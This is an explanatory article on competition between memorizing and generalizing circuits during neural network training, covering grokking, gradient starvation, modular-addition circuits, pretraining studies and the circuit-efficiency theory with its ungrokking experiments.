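# Competition between circuits during neural network training, and which ones win

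## What does it mean for circuits to compete during training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through successive layers of simple units called neurons and produces a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training changes the weights until the answers fit a set of examples, and there is usually more than one way to fit them. For example, a network that learns arithmetic from a list of solved sums can store the list or compute the sums. Sometimes one part of the network stores the answers while another part computes them, and one part can grow at the other's expense during training.

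### Training, testing and circuits

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss would change as each weight changed. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the combined loss as cross-entropy plus α/2 times the square of the parameter norm. The parameter norm is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares),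 and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples without learning anything that applies beyond them, so researchers also measure its accuracy on a test or validation set of similar examples held back from training. Off-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, are a harder test. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a network to tell dogs from cats. The network scored 100% on test photographs altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

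The word "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as detectors for wheels and windows that feed a detector for cars. Varma and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a mechanism that runs all the way from the input to the logits. Competition requires the narrow sense because the rivals are complete routes to an answer, and a wheel detector doesn't produce an answer by itself. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to individual training examples and fails on new ones. A generalizing circuit computes the underlying rule, so it also works on new examples. A subnetwork is defined more crudely, as whatever remains of a network when someone switches off chosen neurons, layers or attention heads (the units that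 move information between positions in a text). It may contain one whole circuit, several, or only pieces.

### Grokking

Much of the research on competing circuits started from a strange training curve. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. They trained the network on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

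Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but at 100,000 steps the network still showed hardly any ability to fill in the half of the table missing from its training data. The loss on that half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. Accuracy on it then began to climb and came close to perfect near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues used the term grokking for generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data.

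The delay in this run is extreme because Power and colleagues left out weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. They used weight decay in most of their other experiments, and on a different task it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other interventions. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed much closer together. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

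Researchers have since found grokking in many kinds of data and networks (*A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026), but they have not agreed on its cause. One hypothesis in the survey is that the network drifts at random among solutions that all fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes. Another explanation is that a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, which cannot be tested with an accuracy curve alone because it concerns what happens inside the network.

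### Why one circuit's success slows another

Circuits can interfere with each other because their outputs are added together. In a transformer, every layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and the network computes its logits from the final total. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that in a transformer with one attention layer and little else, the logits are a sum over separate paths from input to output. Larger networks do not split so cleanly, but the sum is still a useful first approximation. Varma and colleagues used it to simulate grokking, multiplying the logits of the generalizing and memorizing circuits by their respective strengths and adding the results to get the total logit.

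Consider a choice between two answers. Let the margin m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss on this example is log(1 + e^−m), and its slope with respect to m has the size

1/(1 + e^m).

This is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer, and it multiplies the gradient of every weight on this example. At m = 0 the network gives both answers equal probability, so the factor is 0.5. It falls to about 0.12 at m = 2 and about 0.007 at m = 5.

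Now suppose that circuits A and B contribute a and b to the margin, so that m = a + b. For a weight w that belongs only to B, the gradient has the size

1/(1 + e^(a+b)) × (change in b per unit change in w).

Circuit A appears only in the first factor, but it can make that factor much smaller. The factor is 0.5 when neither circuit contributes anything. If A already supplies a margin of 5 and B still supplies nothing, the factor is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. B is as good a solution as it was before, but A has removed nearly all of the error that would have driven B's growth.

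The factor applies to each example separately, so A slows B's growth only on the examples that A gets right. The factor also never reaches zero, so B can keep growing very slowly. This allows a late reversal like the one Power and colleagues saw.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature that identifies the class, and only some examples also have a second, equally reliable feature. If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples, and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident when it sees only the first feature, they proved that the network will be at most 72% confident when it sees only the second. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary can separate the classes. The cats and dogs example still fits the prediction, because brightness was enough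 to classify every training example and whiskers and body shape received little gradient.

Pezeshki and other collaborators took the idea further in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second, and they prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified network. In a toy problem, a network with 500 hidden neurons separated two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary was sufficient, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not help, and neither did weight decay or Adam, an optimizer that enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients.

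A penalty on the size of the logits helped. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because holding the margin down keeps the error, and therefore the gradient, from shrinking to near zero. Pezeshki and colleagues tried the same penalty on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. They tuned the settings of every method with access to the test data, so the 68.4% is probably inflated. The network trained with the penalty still learned colour, but it learned shape as well.

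Attention heads in transformers also have this kind of bottleneck. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the words or symbols before it. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) shows mathematically that the gradient for attending more to a symbol is proportional to the attention it already gets. A head that attends almost entirely to punctuation therefore gets almost no gradient toward attending to the relevant variable. In a small transformer they trained on synthetic computer code, gradients on variable names stayed low while the loss was still high, and later surged. This timing is consistent with starvation, but a late surge alone would also fit other explanations.

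Circuits compete through limited weight norm as well as through the shared error. Weight decay shrinks every weight, whichever circuit it belongs to, and a weight keeps its size only while the cross-entropy gradient offsets the decay. Once A supplies most of the margin, the gradient on B's weights weakens but the decay continues, so B tends to shrink. Varma and colleagues describe training as "reallocating" parameter norm from one circuit to the other, in a direction that depends on their efficiency, meaning how large a logit each produces for a given norm.

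Width is also limited. Olah and colleagues found a single neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they suggest that networks fit in more features by spreading them across neurons. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their output. When two circuits share neurons or dimensions, an update that improves one can damage the other.

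Circuits compete when the growth of one slows the growth of another or makes it shrink, much as trees compete for light. Circuits have no aims, and gradient descent applies one update rule to every weight without inspecting the circuits or choosing between them.

### Four fates of a rival, and how to tell them apart

The circuit that falls behind may be eliminated, meaning that its weights vanish. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes this in networks of 1,000 neurons that had to find three relevant inputs among 40 and multiply them. The neurons active during memorization "die out" once the network generalizes.

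In suppression, a circuit keeps its weights, but another part of the network reduces its output. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with some false answers mixed into the training data. When they added batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's output, it gave low scaling factors to the neurons that stored false answers but didn't remove them. Without any such measure, they found coexistence, in which the rival circuit keeps contributing. With 35% of the training labels corrupted, a network reproduced nearly all of its training answers, including the false ones, and still got nearly every unseen sum right.

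The fourth fate is reuse, in which parts of the rival become parts of the winner. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a possible case in transformers that have to combine facts, and concludes that grokking "merely integrates memorized facts into naturally established circuits". If this is right, the memorized facts are part of the generalizing solution, and such tasks do not fit well with the idea of two separate rivals. Reusing a circuit's parts is different from reusing its neurons. In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, weight decay converted memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. This counts as elimination because the stored answers were lost, even though the network still used the neurons.

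Researchers find out which outcome has occurred by switching off parts of the network. Ablation means replacing the output of chosen neurons, heads or layers with zero or an average value, then running the network again to see what stops working. Pruning means removing parts one after another in a fixed order. Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first and looked for the smallest remaining network that still made all the same predictions as the full one. In five training runs, it had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of the original 1,000 neurons.

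Removing neurons in different orders can test whether memorization and generalization rely on separate neurons. Networks that generalize on modular addition have weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so Doshi and colleagues took a coexistence network, which had memorized false answers but still generalized, and ranked its neurons by how periodic their weights were. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network lost the false answers and stayed accurate on unseen sums. When they removed the most periodic ones first, it lost accuracy on unseen sums and kept the false answers. The first test alone could not rule out that the periodic neurons also helped store the false answers. Together, the tests show that the two groups of neurons do largely separate work.

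Elimination and suppression are harder to separate, because ablating a suppressed circuit changes about as little as ablating an absent one. Telling them apart requires inspecting the weights or running an experiment that restores the suppressed output. Ablating the component that does the suppressing can also help. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons write the negative of what earlier ones wrote, which would cancel it. Reuse shows up when removing one part breaks both the old behaviour and the new one.

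Probes read a network's internal activity without changing it. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels, then classified new images from the activity of single layers. With one exception, at least one layer in each model gave markedly better accuracy on the true labels than the model's own output. The probes show only that the information can be extracted. Although the result looks like a memorizing circuit suppressing a generalizing one, the network may have no circuit that turns this information into an answer.

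Ablation and pruning can also miss a circuit because of the choice of inputs. Merrill and colleagues define their smallest remainder relative to a given set of inputs, so a circuit that affects the output only on other inputs can drop out of the remainder even if it is intact.

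## What happens inside a network that memorizes first and generalizes later?

To see what a network does between fitting its training data and generalizing, researchers first had to work out how it computes its answers once it has generalized, then look for that computation earlier in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

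### Addition as rotation

In arithmetic modulo 113, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and produced a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at each of 40,000 steps, and tested it on the rest. The network fitted its training pairs early, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

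The weights of the finished network rose and fell in regular waves, and this pattern led the researchers to the algorithm. Picture a dial with 113 marks. The network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each increase of 1 in a turns the pointer by k marks. Adding two numbers then means adding two rotations, and the wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

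The attention heads and neurons combine the two rotations by multiplying sines and cosines, following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a+b−c is then 0 or 113, and it is smaller for every other c. The network adds the cosine to the logit of c.

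With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, so the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The five waves all peak together only at the right answer. In the earlier example of 100 + 30, suppose for simplicity that all five count equally. For the right answer, 17, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. The wrong answer 9 is off by 8. Its cosine is 0.998 at frequency 14, almost a tie, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The other three frequencies give 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so the total for 9 is about 1.4.

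Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by ablation, because the periodic weights could have been a side effect of some other method. When they deleted everything from the logits except the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, using different sets of three or four frequencies. A separate competition determines which frequencies a network uses.

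### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Knowing the key frequencies, the researchers could go back to earlier stages of training and measure the generalizing circuit separately from everything else. They defined two quantities:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the key frequencies. It measures how well the generalizing circuit would do alone.
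- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do without the generalizing circuit.

Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorized answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, because they follow no regular wave. Deleting five frequencies should therefore barely affect them.

The two measures divide the training run into three phases:

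| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorization, the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, the ordinary training and test losses barely change, but excluded loss rises, which shows that the training answers depend more and more on the generalizing circuit. The sum of the squared weights falls over the same period, so the network is giving equally good answers with smaller weights. This fits Varma and colleagues' description of training as a reallocation of parameter norm.

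Test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, after the generalizing circuit is in place. The delay occurs because the circuits' outputs are added together. On an unseen sum, the generalizing circuit raises the logit of the right answer, but the memorizing parts add noise because they never stored that sum. When Nanda and colleagues removed this noise by keeping only the key frequencies, partly trained networks became more accurate. Weight decay later has a similar effect by shrinking the memorizing parts, though it may not remove them completely.

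The sudden jump in accuracy is therefore a late stage of a gradual process. This is evidence against the hypothesis that a network drifts at random until it finds a solution that generalizes, since random drift would not produce thousands of steps of steady progress beforehand. The same three phases appeared in the four other runs. All five networks finished memorizing at around step 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

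Both measures need the key frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network, so they describe a run only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. They reverse-engineered only the generalizing circuit and counted whatever remained as the memorizing circuit, so that remainder may not be just a list of stored answers. Merrill and colleagues found evidence of this in a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Before grokking, its accuracy on unseen sums was above chance, at about the level it would reach by using a memorized answer to 3 + 5 when asked for 5 + 3. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

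Regularization, meaning any training method that discourages complicated solutions, was also necessary. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no generalizing circuit formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, and all three runs grokked at rates of 20% and 50%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking. The amount of data also mattered. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 steps.

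More recent work looks for hidden progress without first decoding the algorithm. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, recorded the activity just before the logits for held-out inputs, grouped the inputs by correct answer, and divided the distance between groups by the spread within them. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, this ratio reached 2.5 times its earlier value an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, which happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The overall size of the weights fell to 75% of its earlier value about 450 steps after the jump in accuracy, and Golwala concludes that shrinking weights are a consequence of grokking rather than a precursor. That conclusion depends heavily on the 75% threshold. Nanda and colleagues saw the squared weights fall throughout circuit formation, and in Golwala's experiment on combining permutations, the weights crossed the threshold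 12,600 steps before the network generalized. The early rise in separation is better supported, because it appeared in every run.

### A few neurons take over

In the addition network, the generalizing circuit runs through most of the neurons, with 433 of the 512 responding mainly to a single key frequency. This makes it hard to track two competing circuits neuron by neuron. It is easier in sparse parity, the task Merrill and colleagues chose, where the network must multiply the three relevant inputs among 40. Because there are only 1,000 training examples, the network can also memorize them, and it does so long before its test accuracy jumps.

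Merrill and colleagues used their pruning method to isolate the neurons responsible for the network's predictions at successive points in training. Before the jump, this subnetwork was dense, meaning that the predictions depended on many neurons. As the test loss fell, the subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude, ending as a sparse subnetwork of six or eight neurons.

These numbers are a clue to what the sparse subnetwork computes. Three inputs that are each +1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can solve the task by recognizing one combination each. The researchers also constructed a solution with six neurons. They suspect that the networks learn some version of these two designs, but they did not confirm this from the weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues did so for addition. A solution with four neurons also exists, but none of the five runs found it.

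Next, they tracked three groups of neurons throughout training: those in the final sparse subnetwork, all the others, and a random group the same size as the subnetwork. The groups had similar average norms until slightly before the jump, when the subnetwork's norm grew rapidly and the others' slowly decayed. In plots of individual neurons, those that later died out grew a little at first, while those in the final subnetwork were inactive during memorization. The subnetwork could reproduce the full network's predictions by itself only after its neurons had grown. From then on, the other neurons' predictions matched the full network's less than before.

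Part of this result follows from the method: the researchers picked the winning neurons by their large final weights, so these neurons had to grow at some point. But the method did not determine when they grew, or that mostly different neurons would dominate early and late in training. The pattern also held with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant inputs instead of three.

The circuit becomes detectable much closer to the jump here than in the addition network. This difference may come as much from the measurements as from the networks. Restricted loss can detect a weak circuit hidden by noise, whereas pruning that preserves every prediction finds a circuit only once it dominates the output.

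### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Both of these networks saw the same small set of examples many times. A language model learns mostly in pretraining, a long first stage in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It often sees most of that text only about once. Results from small networks suggest that learning goes differently when examples rarely repeat. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Training and test loss fell in sudden drops, with no gap between them. The network grokked only when they limited it to 700 examples. A sudden gain in ability therefore does not by itself show that a generalizing circuit has displaced a memorizing one.

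*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a delayed jump in copying accuracy in a model with 162 million parameters. The test prompt contained 50 random sequences of tokens followed by the beginning of one of them, and the model had to copy out the rest. The training loss settled after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues also tracked a known circuit called induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. These heads formed in the shallower layers first and in the deeper ones later.

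This study follows an identified circuit through pretraining but does not identify a competing one. The training loss is an average over all the text, so a model may not have learned to copy yet even when its loss has leveled off. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, induction heads also appeared suddenly in a small transformer trained only on new random sequences, where there was nothing to memorize.

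Li, Fan and Zhou (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025) looked for grokking in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, using ten checkpoints (saved copies) from its pretraining. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then scored it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and science.

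Li, Fan and Zhou reported "local" grokking rather than one delayed jump for the whole model. Different groups of texts reached low loss at different times, and performance on related benchmark questions improved later. In the conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), the delays for four groups of mathematical texts are 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps. These figures are coarse because the checkpoints are roughly 120,000 steps apart.

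OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts handled each text. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes of different texts became more alike, and this similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy, with coefficients between 0.93 and 0.98 in absolute value. But any two quantities that change steadily over ten or fewer checkpoints will correlate strongly. Routes also show which experts processed a text but not what they computed, so the study does not identify a memorizing or a generalizing circuit.

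A deeper problem is that low loss on a text doesn't show that the model memorized it, since the model may have learned how such texts usually go. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in near single-pass training, the loss on a text can settle before the model has seen it, and that earlier work might have called this generalization. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model retains ordinary text. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repetition and compared its loss on text it had seen with its loss on new text. The advantage for seen text peaked after about 0.15 billion further tokens and had largely faded after 1 to 5 billion. OLMoE is 70 times larger and may retain more, but the result makes it doubtful that low loss hundreds of thousands of steps later comes mainly from stored text.

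Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, make two other criticisms of the OLMoE study. It fine-tunes the model before each test, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and it has no validation split that separates examples the model has seen from those it hasn't. They built such a split for grammar, using pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". An item counts as exposed if its key phrase ("Paula references" or "Paula reference") occurs word for word in the pretraining text.

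In models with 60 million parameters, exposed items reached 80% accuracy before unexposed ones in five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified for the analysis, usually by 100 to 900 steps. The sixth showed no delay. Splitting the items at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the gap. Word frequency could still explain it, though, because phrases that occur in web text tend to consist of more common words, which a model learns sooner. An item also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the first 2,000 steps, even if the model had already begun to get the item right.

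Muckatira and colleagues found that attention from the critical word to the word that determines its form increased in a small number of heads, and that different patterns involved different heads. This suggests where a circuit might be, but they did not trace one. Accuracy alone cannot show that a circuit formed, because *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* found that high accuracy on unseen cases and the formation of a particular reasoning path can each occur without the other.

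The word "grokking" is also used more loosely. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. When the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual texts and generalized more, which the paper calls the beginning of grokking. Grokking in the original sense happens within one training run, but this paper compares models trained on different amounts of data. It also measures stored information without locating any circuits.

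In the best evidence on stored text in pretraining, recitation and basic grammar develop together, rather than memorization coming first and generalization later. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints and training data. They selected passages that the finished model can recite, meaning that it produces the next 32 tokens exactly when given the previous 32. By step 10,000, a model with 1 billion parameters already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages correctly, almost twice the share for comparable passages that it never learned to recite. Its score on grammatical sentence pairs reached a first plateau at about the same step.

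Eichin and colleagues also estimated how each part of a training update changed the loss on these passages. For passages that occur more than five times in the training data, updates from other text raised the loss from about step 256 until the end of training, so the model kept partly overwriting them and needed the repetitions to restore them. For rarer memorized passages, updates from other text raised the loss very little on average, which may explain how they survived with so few repetitions. Unlike the competing circuits in modular addition, a memorized passage and a rule of grammar are mostly used for different predictions, so one does not make the other redundant. The researchers could remove the memorized passages from the finished model by altering a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower layers. This shows that those parameters matter for recitation, but not how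 they produce it.

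## Why can a slower circuit displace one that already fits the data?

Nanda and colleagues' addition network fitted its training pairs without the rotation circuit, but later came to depend on that circuit. Training could still change the network after it fitted the data because weight decay penalizes large weights, so a network can lower its loss by giving equally good answers with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues based their explanation of grokking on this.

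### The circuit that needs less norm

A circuit that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by producing larger logits, so the gradient keeps pushing its weights up while weight decay pushes them down. The weights settle where the two forces cancel.

When the memorizing circuit stops growing, some error remains, just enough to offset the weight decay on it. This error also acts on a small generalizing circuit elsewhere in the network. If that circuit produces a given logit with a smaller weight norm, the decay on it is weaker, so it can grow at a level of error that only keeps the memorizing circuit steady. As it grows, the error falls below the level that offsets the decay on the memorizing circuit, which then shrinks.

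Varma and colleagues list three conditions that together produce grokking:

1. The network can form both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

To show that these conditions are sufficient, they simulated the competition with two fixed lookup tables in place of a neural network. Both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer on every training example. On test examples, the generalizing table (G) still does so, but the memorizing table (M) gives its logit of 1 to a wrong answer. The total logit is

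w_G o_G + w_M o_M,

where o_G and o_M are the tables' outputs and w_G and w_M are their strengths. Gradient descent changes only the strengths.

Each strength is the product of two subweights, for instance w_G = w_G1 × w_G2. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other, so the sizes of the subweights control the speed of learning. In every run the first subweights started at zero. In the main run the second subweight started at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing table. A strength initially grows at a rate proportional to the square of its second subweight, so w_G started out growing 40,000 times more slowly than w_M.

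The norms were also set by hand. At a strength of 1, the memorizing table had a norm of 2 and the generalizing table a norm of 1, so the same logits cost the memorizing table four times the penalty. Varma and colleagues then removed either the efficiency advantage or the difference in speed:

| Run | Norm of G (M: 2) | Starting second subweight of G (M: 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1 | 0.005 | G grows noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaces M; test loss falls late |
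| G less efficient | 4 | 0.005 | G never grows; test loss stays high |
| Equal speed | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls with training loss; no delay |

They did not simulate a network without a generalizing circuit, but clearly only the memorizing table would remain, and it gets every test example wrong.

The simulation shows that the conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them. It also doesn't explain why generalizing circuits develop more slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an unsolved puzzle. Efficiency alone doesn't determine whether the memorizing circuit vanishes or only shrinks, since a theorem in the paper allows both.

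A real training run followed a similar course. Varma and colleagues split a transformer's logits into two parts, attributing the regular waves to the generalizing rotation circuit and the rest to memorization. By step 200 the network had perfect training accuracy and its norm was at its peak. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen and the rotation circuit gave the right answer a higher logit than the memorizing circuit did. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. The crossover in logits probably came later than this split suggests, because on training examples the wave part can include some of the memorized answers.

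### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that whether a general rule is more efficient than a list of answers depends on the amount of data. Suppose a network has learned a set of examples and someone adds one more. A generalizing circuit already answers the new example correctly, so the same weights still work at the same norm. A memorizing circuit will almost always get it wrong, so its weights have to change to accommodate the new answer, and the norm needed for a given logit rises.

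Let P_gen be the norm that the generalizing circuit needs to produce some fixed logit, and P_mem(D) the norm that the memorizing circuit needs after storing D examples. P_gen stays constant as D grows, while P_mem(D) rises. With fewer than five examples, say, a list should need less norm than the machinery of rotations, so P_mem starts below P_gen. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the point where they meet:

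P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

The theory predicts grokking when the training set is much larger than D_crit. When the training set is much smaller, the memorizing circuit is more efficient and should remain dominant however long training lasts.

The two norms may never become equal if the set of possible examples is small. That could explain why Power and colleagues' network never generalized on x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of the table. It is also possible that the network had no efficient circuit available for that polynomial, or too little time to form one.

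The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in the equation for D_crit. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so their ranking stays the same. As long as there is some decay, the theory predicts that making it stronger can speed up the transition but will not change D_crit.

### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113. The first was that only memorization becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. To test it, they needed some networks that only memorized and others that only generalized. They produced the first kind by assigning random answers to the training pairs, which left no rule to learn. For the second, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the regular waves. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random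 starting weights, then compared the norms of networks that had similar logits for the right answer.

The most direct evidence for the theory is that the memorizing networks needed more norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks did not. But the norms varied widely between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

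Using random answers may also make memorizing real sums look less efficient than it is. Since 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, a network can store one answer for both, a form of memorization that Varma and colleagues mention. It can't do this when the answers are random. If memorizing real sums is more efficient than these networks suggest, D_crit is higher than they imply, but memorization would still become less efficient with more data.

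#### Reversing the outcome

If the winner depends on the amount of data, removing data from a network that has already generalized should bring memorization back. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset. One set of 70 runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts for each size.

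When the subset was small enough, the networks could no longer answer the pairs left out, even though they had trained on those pairs earlier. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero as subset size decreased. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but this subset contained only pairs they had already trained on. The result is also hard to explain if grokking is delayed only because the general solution is hard to find, since these networks had already found it.

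The logits changed more gradually than the accuracy. Across these runs, the ratio of the generalizing circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. A smooth shift in the circuits' relative strength can therefore abruptly change the network's answers.

The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay would not affect how far a network ungroks. The accuracy curves for different strengths were almost identical. The strength also did not affect the drop in accuracy on most of nine other tasks, which involved modular arithmetic and permutations.

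*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) reports that networks learning addition modulo 97 grok only within a narrow range of weight decay. This does not necessarily conflict with Varma and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. Varma and colleagues looked at where a generalizing network settled after its data shrank, while Manir and Rupa counted whether a new network reached 99% test accuracy within a limited number of steps. In one group of five runs with identical settings, three generalized between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one at step 212,000, and one not at all within 400,000 steps. Given this variation, weak decay could delay many runs past the step limit without changing which circuit would eventually win. Very strong decay can prevent a network from fitting its training data at all, which is how Manir and Rupa explain a configuration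 in which none of five runs grokked.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) also finds that generalization comes sooner with stronger weight decay. In its fitted formula, the time to generalization is proportional to the strength of weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the decay shortens the time by about a third. The paper also finds that weight decay helps determine whether a run generalizes. This would contradict the theory only if the runs that did not generalize would never do so, however long they trained.

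#### Evenly matched circuits

Near D_crit the two circuits are about equally efficient. In theory, either one could take over completely, or both could persist in a mixture, which would produce a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. To find it, they trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of D_crit because the delay before test accuracy rises grows steeply as the dataset shrinks.

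At least six of the 200 networks ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others spent millions of epochs (passes through the training set) at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, then its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues speculate that it had found a more efficient generalizing circuit. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training, which would mean that their partial accuracy was a temporary plateau rather than a balance between two circuits.

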